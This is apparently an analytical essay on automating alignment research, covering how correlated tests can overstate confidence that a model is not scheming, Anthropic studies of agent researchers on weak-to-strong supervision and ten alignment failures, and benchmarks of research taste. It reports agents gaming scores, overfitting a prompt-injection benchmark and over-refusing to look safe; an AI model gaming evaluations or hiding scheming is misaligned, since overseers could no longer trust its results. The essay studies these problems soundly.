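| Tests passed | Probability of scheming if the tests are independent | Probability of scheming with a 10% chance that the shared assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
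| 20 | 0.000000007% | 2.4% |

After about five tests, more passes barely change the second estimate, but a study of the assumption itself would. If the developer could reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.25%. No number of further tests of the same kind could achieve that, so the developer's most valuable skill is now choosing which study to run next.

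Someone who rechecked the ten tests one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the mistake is treating them as independent. Human researchers can easily make this mistake too. In the emergent misalignment work, GPT-4.1 would probably have kept looking fine however many times someone asked it the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues found the problem only by changing the questions.

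The example simplifies the problem in one way, because the developer knows the shared assumption and can quantify it. Bowkis and colleagues expect some connections to be easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internals, and others to be unknown. Copies of one agent share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and whole research programs rest on the same concepts.

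Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal the connection either. For example, suppose that either none or exactly two of three papers are wrong, and that the four possible combinations are equally likely. Learning that one paper is wrong doesn't change the probability that any particular one of the others is wrong. But if you know whether each of two papers is wrong, you can work out whether the third is.

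The connections can also change from one generation of agents to the next. Several papers might safely rely on the assumption that a model cannot manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to do so, those papers all fail at once. A developer could try to simplify the assessment by having an agent pick out the few most important papers, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgment.

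Some readers of the paper expect wasted effort more than overconfidence. One argued in an online discussion that people will know some of the agents' research is sloppy but not which parts, so they will give all of it less weight. A developer with millions of AI-written papers might then learn only as much as it would from thousands of human ones.

Sensible people probably would behave that way, but it matters how they apply the discount. Suppose a cautious reader of the ten invented tests assumes that a schemer would pass each one with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. Ten passes still reduce the estimate to about 0.4%, and twenty reduce it to under 0.01%. Distrusting each test a little only makes the estimate fall toward zero more slowly. The reader has to distrust the ten tests as a group, which requires at least a guess about what they have in common.

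### The bottleneck in asking precise questions

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, arrives at much the same stages by asking what holds alignment research back. He thinks AI will quickly automate a task if the task is well specified, its output is easy to check, feedback is fast and training data is plentiful. It also helps if the task doesn't draw on many fields. Running a known experiment with given settings meets all these conditions, and in March 2026 he expected AI to automate such work almost completely within six to twelve months.

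Africa thinks the real bottleneck is what he calls formalization, or turning a vague concern into a precise, answerable question. For example, many researchers worry about "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training to hide other aims. To test for it, someone must define it precisely enough to write an evaluation, and then have good reason to believe that the evaluation tests the right thing. Africa says that three of his team's five research agendas state explicitly that the team hasn't found the right precise questions. Research also requires strategic judgment beyond formalization, such as deciding what the field should work on or how far mixed evidence justifies trusting a model. He suspects that strategic judgment will be the last part that AI automates.

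An agent can already suggest twenty possible definitions of a concept. Africa doubts that it can tell which one captures the concern, and he expected this to remain true for at least 18 months, until about September 2027. In the meantime, AI might make people about twice as good at formalization. If so, people who know which experiments to run will become more valuable as experiments get easier to run.

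Errors in formalization are dangerous because a poor definition can still produce a working test. An evaluation built on the wrong idea of deceptive alignment will run without errors and give a score, and an agent that implemented it perfectly would do well on a replication benchmark. If agents were bad at formalization and everyone could tell, this would be only a bottleneck, which would slow developers down but wouldn't mislead them.

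Africa is open about how little evidence he has. He calls the quantitative evidence on whether AI can do formalization "Thin!" and asks readers to tell him about any good benchmarks. His evidence on strategic judgment is mostly that people who predict the automation of other research don't claim that strategic judgment will soon be automated too.

Africa's own figures show how quickly AI can improve at technical work. In March, the best model had solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, up from about 10% a few months before. That is a good reason to be wary of forecasts that AI will be slow to learn a skill. It is only weak evidence about formalization, though, because people can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem. He also allows that research taste may be a product of reasoning and search, in which case agents could acquire it suddenly.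 Better ways of checking claims about alignment would also turn some formalization into ordinary technical work.

He identifies one disagreement that much of this depends on. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks people may be able to verify safety cases fairly well using independent lines of evidence. If he is right, Africa says, strategic judgment matters much less, because people could collect the evidence and weigh it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith also argues that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. That is a serious reason to expect reviewers to cope with individual experiments. Whether they could cope with the whole assessment depends on how independent the lines of evidence are. In the invented example, independence made the difference between 0.0004%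 and 2.4%.

The same caution applies to the case for worrying. Bowkis and colleagues thank Africa for reviewing their paper and credit Griffin with contributing substantially to its core content. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

### Judgment inside the crisp tasks, and surprises outside the plan

Tasks that look crisp also contain judgment calls, as Bowkis and colleagues themselves stress, so developers would not catch all the risky judgments by keeping people in the missing stages and leaving the rest to agents. An agent that searches for misbehavior in a model has to decide what to look for, what kind of environment to build, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. An agent rerunning the secure-code control condition might have to decide what to do with garbled answers. If it throws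 out too many, it could lose some of the misaligned ones.

These choices belong to implementing and running, the stage that benchmarks grade most thoroughly, but a rubric covers only the choices its designers thought of. The hard judgments are concentrated in the missing stages, but some occur throughout the rest of the work, where they are arguably harder to supervise because nobody has marked them as judgments. The simplest form of the view, which places the dangerous errors in the missing stages, is therefore too simple.

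Some fuzzy tasks may also be easier to check than they appear. One reader, who works on verifying AI systems that operate in the physical world, pointed out that engineers already have ways to measure whether their tests covered the situations that matter. Using these measures would replace part of a vague overall judgment with something people can count. The reader conceded that they don't solve the problem of correlated evidence and can't show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment.

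Other readers thought Bowkis and colleagues pictured research too narrowly. In their model, agents and people produce evidence, someone combines it into an assessment, and the cycle repeats with the next system. One reader objected that this leaves out serendipity and the outside perspectives that sometimes change which questions researchers ask. The reader gave the example of mortgage securities before 2008, when analysts estimated how likely mortgages were to fail together using data from years when house prices had only risen. Combining the data more cleverly wouldn't have helped, because the range of evidence was too narrow and nobody involved had much reason to question it.

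This objection strengthens the case for worrying. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on judging and combining results, and mention the steering of research only briefly. But a team discovered emergent misalignment while studying something else, because it took a strange answer seriously. A program that assigned agents to work through a list of known risks would not have had this one on its list. In the invented example, too, the first sign that the shared assumption was false might well be an odd result in a test meant for another purpose, and it would help only if the agent running that test decided to follow it up.

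## The view that graded problems are enough to start with

Bowkis and colleagues worry about a future in which agents do most of alignment research. Other researchers focus on what they could hand over to agents now. Jan Leike, who drew the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, thinks this is already a lot. In *Alignment is not solved*, he lists areas where alignment researchers can already measure progress. In one, an auditor model tries to provoke another model into misbehaving, and a third model grades the result. For areas with no such measure, he suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimize against it, and refining it until it is hard to game.

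Handing the measurable work to agents would free people for the rest. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026) that their field has far more promising directions than researchers. Working on well-specified problems leaves people less time for the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgment. Leike says decisions that draw on research taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on alignment research. Time is a fair measure of how much labor agents could save even if they never acquire any taste, though it is a poor measure of importance, since one bad decision can waste weeks of work.

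At first, Leike only needs a model that is as good at alignment research as his colleagues and that they can trust to do it. They could still understand its work, because it would be in their own field, and it could then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. The idea is several years old. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast episode, describes the team that OpenAI set up under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which had four years to build a trustworthy, human-level alignment researcher and have it solve the rest of the problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said one reason for his optimism was that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research.

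Two studies have since tested agents on scored alignment problems. Both come from Anthropic and use agents that run on its Claude models. The studies have two authors in common, and Leike is an author of the first. Anthropic is therefore reporting on its own product, and on a plan that Leike, one of its senior researchers, has long argued for. Both teams have released their code, so outsiders can check the results.

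### Weak teachers and strong students

The first study is about weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In the usual setup, as the AI research group EleutherAI describes it, researchers train a small model on a task and have it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then train a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on the correct labels. That copy's performance, called the strong ceiling, shows how well the student could have done with a perfect teacher.

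The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test, such as the percentage of correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a PGR of 0.75. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

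Wen and colleagues used two open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Half of the test data came from datasets that the models had not trained on, so a good score required some transfer to unfamiliar examples. As a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23.

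They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers, or AARs. Each agent worked in its own sandbox but could read the others' findings and code. It didn't have the correct labels, but it could send predictions to a server any number of times and get back a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction and no procedure. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

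The agents did more than tune known methods. One of their ideas, which they called Overlap Density, checks how well each of the teacher's labels fits the way the student already groups similar examples, then trains the student only on the half that fit best. It reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues found this idea rather alien, but they could follow it. They say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with such solutions would have, which gives some support to Leike's view of evaluation.

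The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates how much better the agents were. The two authors tuned published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the authors worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, compared with the agents' 800. The 0.23 measures how far careful tuning takes existing methods, but it is weak evidence of what good researchers could invent in 800 hours. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test data more like practice data. The 0.97 is therefore probably a little too high, even though they disqualified entries where they caught agents gaming the score.

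The results on new datasets matter more. The researchers tested the agents' two best methods on datasets where the task was to judge whether a math solution or a piece of code was correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on math but made performance on code worse. It relied on the student's own first guesses, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

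The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training systems. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78 and describes another that reached 0.93, so it seems to have been a good method but not the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial badly, because they made Sonnet choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data at hand. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a single failed trial.

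### Ten alignment failures

If agents learn the quirks of one dataset, an obvious remedy is to score them on several. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), with a problem closer to the daily work of a safety team. The agents had to train a model to misbehave less. The ten kinds of misbehavior were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

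For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model on one chip for about half an hour, received a score and started again. Across all ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

The score resembles the PGR. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues work out how much of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect score the method has closed:

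c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is their geometric mean:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Methods that fix one benchmark and neglect another score poorly under this formula. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is only about 32%. If it makes no progress on the third, the overall score is zero. Chen and colleagues also reject any method that makes the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school math or following instructions.

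The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. To check whether the improvement was real, the researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains also held when the researchers applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Some hidden benchmarks were tougher tests than others. The one for prompt injection put the model in a new setting where it used tools, while the one for power seeking used unseen games from a benchmark on which the agents had already been trying to raise their scores.

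The last check used Petri, an automated auditor that invents a scenario, talks to the model for several turns and rates its worst behavior from 1 to 10, with 10 the most dangerous. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than untrained ones on almost every failure, but the size of the improvement varied a great deal. The agents' top benchmark scores for deception and prompt injection were similar, at 82% and 79%. But in three-turn audits, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. If a rating of 1 is perfect, training closed about 86% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect rating for prompt injection, and 28% for deception. On deception, the winning method did no better in the audit than one from the middle of the leaderboard, so much of the agents' later gains may have improved nothing outside the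 benchmarks.

The requirement to preserve other abilities was also looser than it sounds, because the researchers used small samples and their check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and contributed 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, and the people earned $150.

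Anthropic's own summary of the study reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the 85% is the average of the agents' best methods across several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. When the best method from each side is compared, Claude's performed 20% better, according to the same summary.

Even that comparison favors the agents, because the human researchers never saw a result. If someone's idea improved safety but damaged the model's math, it scored zero and the person had no chance to fix it. An agent could adjust the settings and try again. The best of about 150 noisy scores will also usually look better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they take it as support for a division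 of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

In a final experiment with a more realistic target, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. This result is impressive, and closer to what a developer would want than anything in the first study. However, Petri supplied both the score Sonnet was trying to improve and the final comparison, so the result lacks the independent check that the hidden benchmarks provided for the smaller models.

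### What people decided before the agents began

In both studies the agents did a lot of research. They formed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and worked out why some of them failed. But people had already made several decisions before the agents began.

| Decision | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Ten failures, widely studied and plausible in a deployed model |
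| Metric | PGR | Geometric mean over three to five benchmarks |
| Models | A pair with a large gap in ability, both quick to train | Small open models with plenty of room to improve |
| Data | Three datasets, with patterns that would give away the answers removed where the authors found them | Public benchmarks, after checking about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each |
| Held-out tests | Unfamiliar chat data, then math and code | One hidden benchmark per failure, larger models and Petri audits |
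| Rules | No access to correct labels; unlimited scoring | Half an hour of training; no help from stronger models; no significant loss of ability |

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments that show how much these decisions matter. In the first, they scored a team of agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, and the agents closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, their winning method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The agents had improved the score they were given without producing a useful defense against prompt injection.

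In the second, twelve agents spent a week training a much larger model against Petri. The highest-scoring attempt got more than twice the winner's score, but a rule the researchers had set beforehand excluded it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. They included the rule because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. Without it, the winning model would have been less helpful but had an excellent safety score.

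Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding metrics, data and models that agents can optimize against without overfitting. Anthropic adds that the volume of experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, because agents can try so many ideas that they stumble on the ones a gifted researcher would have picked. In Chen's study, giving agents a human idea to start from didn't raise their scores.

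The argument about volume works if a score can be used to identify which of the 150 ideas was good. Without one, someone has to read all 150. Leike suggests that agents could filter their own findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times. One reader of his post replied that copies of a single model tend to make the same subtle mistakes, so agreement among them is a weak check.

### A fixed benchmark or a fallible judge

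A fair objection is that this moves the judgment that graded tasks leave out into the design of the evaluation. Someone still has to decide what is worth measuring, which comparisons would rule out a fake improvement, and what a high score would show. These decisions are the first, third and sixth stages of research, and they include the work that Africa calls formalization. Bowkis and colleagues cite Wen's study as an example of early automation, in which people still have to judge whether the results will carry over to other settings, whether the agents have improved the metric without improving what it stands for, and whether the experiments are broad enough.

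Wen and colleagues would probably agree with most of this, since they want people to spend their time on evaluations. The disagreement is about whether judgment is safer in evaluations, and Chen and colleagues think it is. They say the danger Bowkis describes applies to work that people have to judge, whereas in their study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works."

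This reply has considerable merit. A reviewer who reads a thousand papers by agents will get tired and may accept a flawed but persuasive one. A benchmark's designers can take their time over a few hundred test questions, have colleagues look for flaws, and then apply the same standard to every method. An agent trying to raise its score on a fixed benchmark also gains nothing by sounding convincing. This weakens Bowkis's main reason for expecting hidden errors, which is that agents are under pressure to please reviewers.

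But the word "objective" is too strong, because people chose the benchmarks and language models grade some of them. A revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, instead contrasts "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" with "open-ended human judgment". This is more accurate and weakens the claim only slightly. The designers still use human judgment, but only once, before they see any results. If they get it wrong, though, all the methods the agents find will have been selected for doing well on a flawed test.

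If the test is fixed in advance, researchers also can't adapt it when something surprises them. GPT-4.1 passed the standard questions for emergent misalignment and misbehaved only when researchers presented the questions differently. Before November 2024, there was no benchmark for emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues name the lack of a test as the first way their approach could fail. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one, so the agents have no score to improve.

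They suggest three lines of research. The first is a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into an evaluation. The second is a way to estimate very small risks accurately enough for agents to work on reducing them, even when researchers have rarely seen the failure happen. The third is a forecaster that would learn from past generations of models to predict which new or rare failures the next generation will show. Developers could partly grade the forecaster by waiting to see which failures turned up, though it would learn only from the ones people had noticed. All three are still proposals, and for now people have to find the new failures.

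### From scored problems to unscored ones

The most ambitious argument for starting with graded problems is that solving some of them might make ungraded ones tractable. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision for this reason, which Anthropic explains in its summary. The agents work on a well-defined version of the problem, where the PGR measures their progress. If they discover a method that lets a strong model learn well from a weak teacher in every field where it is tried, people could use it with themselves as the weak teacher. They could train models this way to evaluate work that is hard to score, such as planning a research project. Those models could give agents the feedback they need to start on problems that have no score.

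Each step depends on the one before. The agents have managed the first step on small models. The second needs a method that works across fields, and so far the best one lost about half its score on code, while the runner-up made results there worse. Nobody in either study attempted the third. Leike acknowledges that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite making them the focus of its research on supervising advanced models for much of 2025. He doesn't really know why, but his best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has correct labels.

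The third step also has a problem that better methods won't remove. To calculate a PGR, researchers need the strong ceiling, and to measure that they need correct labels. They have these for math and code, but for a task like planning research they would have to apply the method and hope that it worked. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training on easy tasks in general. Developers would have to predict how well the skill carries over to hard tasks, because they couldn't measure it. The teacher's mistakes might also be different. A method that helps a student avoid copying the errors of a half-billion-parameter model may not help it avoid copying a bias that most human experts share.

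Developers could still test part of this step on judgments they can eventually check. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict whether a given fix will work before anyone runs an experiment. Researchers could have people make weak guesses about a batch of planned experiments, train a model on those guesses, and compare the guesses and the model's predictions with the results. That would be a graded test of one part of research taste, but it would only cover experiments whose success someone already knows how to measure.

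## Whether agents can choose questions and hypotheses

The two views differ first on who should set the direction of research. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the decisions where reviewers are least likely to catch an agent's mistakes, while Anthropic's researchers think agents may need little taste if they can try enough ideas. So far, AI companies seem to make this decision themselves. In a May 2026 risk report cited in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), the evaluation organization METR found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

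People use "research taste" for at least three abilities: choosing a question, proposing a hypothesis with an experiment to test it, and predicting which idea will work before anyone has tested it. In the emergent misalignment study, following up the strange answer was an example of choosing a question, and suggesting that models respond to ill intent was an example of proposing a hypothesis. The AI researchers in the team's survey failed at prediction, but some of them may be excellent at choosing questions.

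Prediction is the easiest of the three to test because running the experiment gives the answer.

### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. Language models had to predict, without the results, which idea did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't simply remember the answer. Jiaxin Wen, the first author, later led the April 2026 study of automated alignment researchers.

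The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes earlier papers. It picked the better idea 77% of the time. Without the fine-tuning, it scored 51.9% with the same tool, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen, Si and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which may be a little harsh because they counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it again with the two ideas in reverse order. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% on that test.

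They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, who worked in groups of five on 45 pairs from topics they knew. The groups' majority votes were right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system, a difference of seven pairs. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, raised the human score to just 60%. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgment, and someone deciding what to work on for the next six months would presumably think for longer. The result suggests that experts are not very good at these judgments, at least when they have to be quick.

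The system also got 21 of 33 right (63.6%) on unpublished ideas, each paired with a standard method. This rules out memorization, but the sample is small.

In a 2026 successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan got a similar score from a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and asked which idea in each pair scored higher on a particular benchmark. Their fine-tuned model, with eight billion parameters, was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. A version that explained its reasoning first reached 71.35%. The dataset included only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations, and a researcher with two promising ideas may face a closer choice.

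According to Kanke, other recent work predicts which of two programs will score higher, which training recipe will give the lowest error, and how much a change to a recipe will improve a benchmark score. These studies all check predictions against measured results, which is more objective than asking people which idea they like, but it also means that someone else has already chosen the goal and come up with the candidates. An idea can score well on an unimportant benchmark. Failed projects that nobody wrote up are also mostly missing from the data. The question behind emergent misalignment would not fit this format, because it didn't involve comparing two methods by their scores.

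### Proposing experiments

In rTaste, agents decide what to test. Kanke gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, along with their code. The papers were so new that the agents could find little follow-up work to copy. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments. For each experiment, it stated a hypothesis, registered a threshold for the result to pass, and estimated the probability of passing. It then ranked the five. Each model did this once on its own and once as a team of copies with two proposers, a critic and a lead.

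Separate agents then tried to run every experiment, including the ones ranked last, with one data-center chip and at most 45 minutes each. Three AI auditors judged the results, and two AI judges searched for earlier work on the same idea.

Of the 415 experiments, the judges rated 194 (47%) sound, valuable and new. That is a good rate for agents that started with only a paper, though "new" mostly means that nobody had published the idea in the few weeks since the paper came out. Kanke asked each model to list ten follow-ups to each paper without searching or looking at the code, and 44% of the experiments matched something on those lists. For one paper, the four larger models all listed the same check first, both alone and as teams. A final group of AI reviewers thought only 73 of the 194 good experiments went beyond the paper in ways few researchers would think of. About 5% of all completed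 experiments opened a new direction.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the unusual experiments, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the papers. Today's agents may not all have the same level of taste.

The agents' forecasts were less impressive. Kanke measured them with the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails, and lower scores are better. The agents averaged 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by always forecasting the success rate from the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five registrations, did about equally well. The agents had also read the code and searched the literature,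 but this didn't measurably improve their forecasts.

The threshold is also an imperfect standard, because the agent sets it. For one paper, four sets of proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three sets had a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed. If people count only the passes, an agent that sets harder tests will appear to have worse ideas.

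### Matching what researchers published

Another way to judge proposals is to check whether human researchers later did the same work. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared these with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026. On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

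The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another, which is not very well either. For ideas, an AI judge compares five parts of each document: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Each part has a weight that depends on its rarity:

weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on that part)

In machine-learning systems, about 28% of papers match another paper on the problem and 4% on the approach, so a match on the problem has a weight of 1.8 and a match on the approach has a weight of 4.6. A proposal that shares a paper's problem and motivation but not its approach or plan gets about 27% of the credit. The score therefore depends more on how an agent would tackle a problem than on which problem it picks.

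The agents did relatively well at picking problems. Zhong and colleagues found that groups of research agents with assigned topics worked on most of the tasks that people did and used most of the same methods. But the agents combined tasks and methods differently, and even the best group covered only about half of the human combinations. In one paper, for example, human researchers addressed the overhead of fetching parts of a large model from memory by training the model to reuse recently fetched parts. An agent working on the same problem proposed predicting which parts the model would need, without changing the model.

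Both ideas are reasonable, and publishing one doesn't make the other worse. Researchers follow each other's work and choose projects partly based on funding, equipment and what reviewers will accept. A proposal in early 2024 to test whether insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned would have matched almost nothing published that year, but it would have been one of the best ideas at the time.

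Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents, half of them human papers, without knowing which were which. The ratings were only loosely related to how often a model's ideas matched human ones. Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and got the worst ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet reviewers rated its proposals slightly above the human papers for soundness and well above them for contribution.

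On average, though, reviewers rated the proposals lower for expected success, giving them 50 out of 100 compared with 71 for the human papers. Among proposals and papers with no counterpart in the other group, the gap was 26 points. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents' unusual proposals are mostly weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. That may be right, but the reviewers thought 86% of the proposals and 39% of the human papers were AI-written, which could have affected their scores. Expected success is also only a guess. Kanke cites earlier work in which experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

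Most of the six models were small or cheap, so the 18% isn't a measure of what the strongest agents can do. But stronger models might not score higher, since the two oldest models in the study matched more human ideas than the four newer ones.

### Choosing what to pursue

Proposing five good experiments is of limited use if the agent can't tell which to run first. In rTaste, the agent's top choice was the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent listed first was the favorite about as often. Agents tend to start with the obvious idea and rank their ideas roughly in the order they wrote them, so the ranking may add very little to the original order.

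The auditors are a questionable standard. They are AI models too, and they judged the experiments after seeing the results. They also gave higher ranks to obvious follow-ups and to experiments that passed their thresholds. An agent with unusual but good taste would probably do badly by this measure. Kanke notes that there was no human baseline, and that the agents knew every experiment would run regardless of the ranking. They might think harder if their ranking decided which experiments ran.

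Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested something closer to choosing a research question. They showed eight models a project's goal and results, then asked which of two directions it should take next. The project's authors had recommended one direction, and the other came from a similar paper. Across 80 pairs, the models consistently chose the authors' direction 45.0% to 67.5% of the time, depending on the model, and the other direction 15.0% to 36.2% of the time. In the remaining cases, their choice depended on the order of the options.

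Trehan and Chopra sensibly don't treat the authors' recommendation as correct. In their small human pilot, people chose it in only 58 of 95 responses. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was also closer in wording to the project description. Always picking the closer text would therefore have matched the authors' choice 80% of the time, more often than any model did, and this requires no research taste. The study can show what models prefer, but not whether their preferences are good.

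Models may also approve research ideas too readily to be much help in deciding which ones to drop. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from conference submissions that reviewers had scored for soundness. Kanke reports that the models they tested leaned strongly toward approval.

### Whether agents benefit from being given a direction

Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers each compared agents that people had given a research direction with agents that chose their own, and their results appear to be opposite.

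In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision. In one team, each agent had its own vague starting point, such as using tools to examine a model's internals or reweighting the training data. The other team had no assigned starting points. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score, but the undirected team still recovered almost three times as much of the performance gap as the human baseline.

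The undirected agents had quickly settled on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The researchers tracked this by sorting every idea into one of 11 families and calculating the entropy of the mix:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of agents working in one family. The entropy is about 3.2 bits when nine agents work in nine different families and zero when they all work in the same one. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team but not in the directed one.

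In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents one idea from an experienced safety researcher in each of 30 runs. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same alignment failures, agents chose their own direction and did about equally well. Giving five agents working together five different human ideas didn't help either. The score kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

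| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Seven well-studied alignment failures |
| Model behind the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What people supplied | A vague approach, different for each agent | One researcher's detailed idea per run |
| Reading the agents started with | Code for existing methods | A survey of earlier methods, for both groups |
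| Size of the comparison | One team of nine against another | 30 runs against 30 |
| Result | Directed agents did clearly better | No clear difference |

Neither team has tested why the results differ, so any explanation is inference. The results may differ partly because the comparisons tested different things. The April comparison mainly varied whether the agents started in different places, while the main August comparison tested whether a person's idea was a better starting point than an agent's own, so both findings could be true. But the August test with five different ideas was closer to the April comparison, and it also found no benefit.

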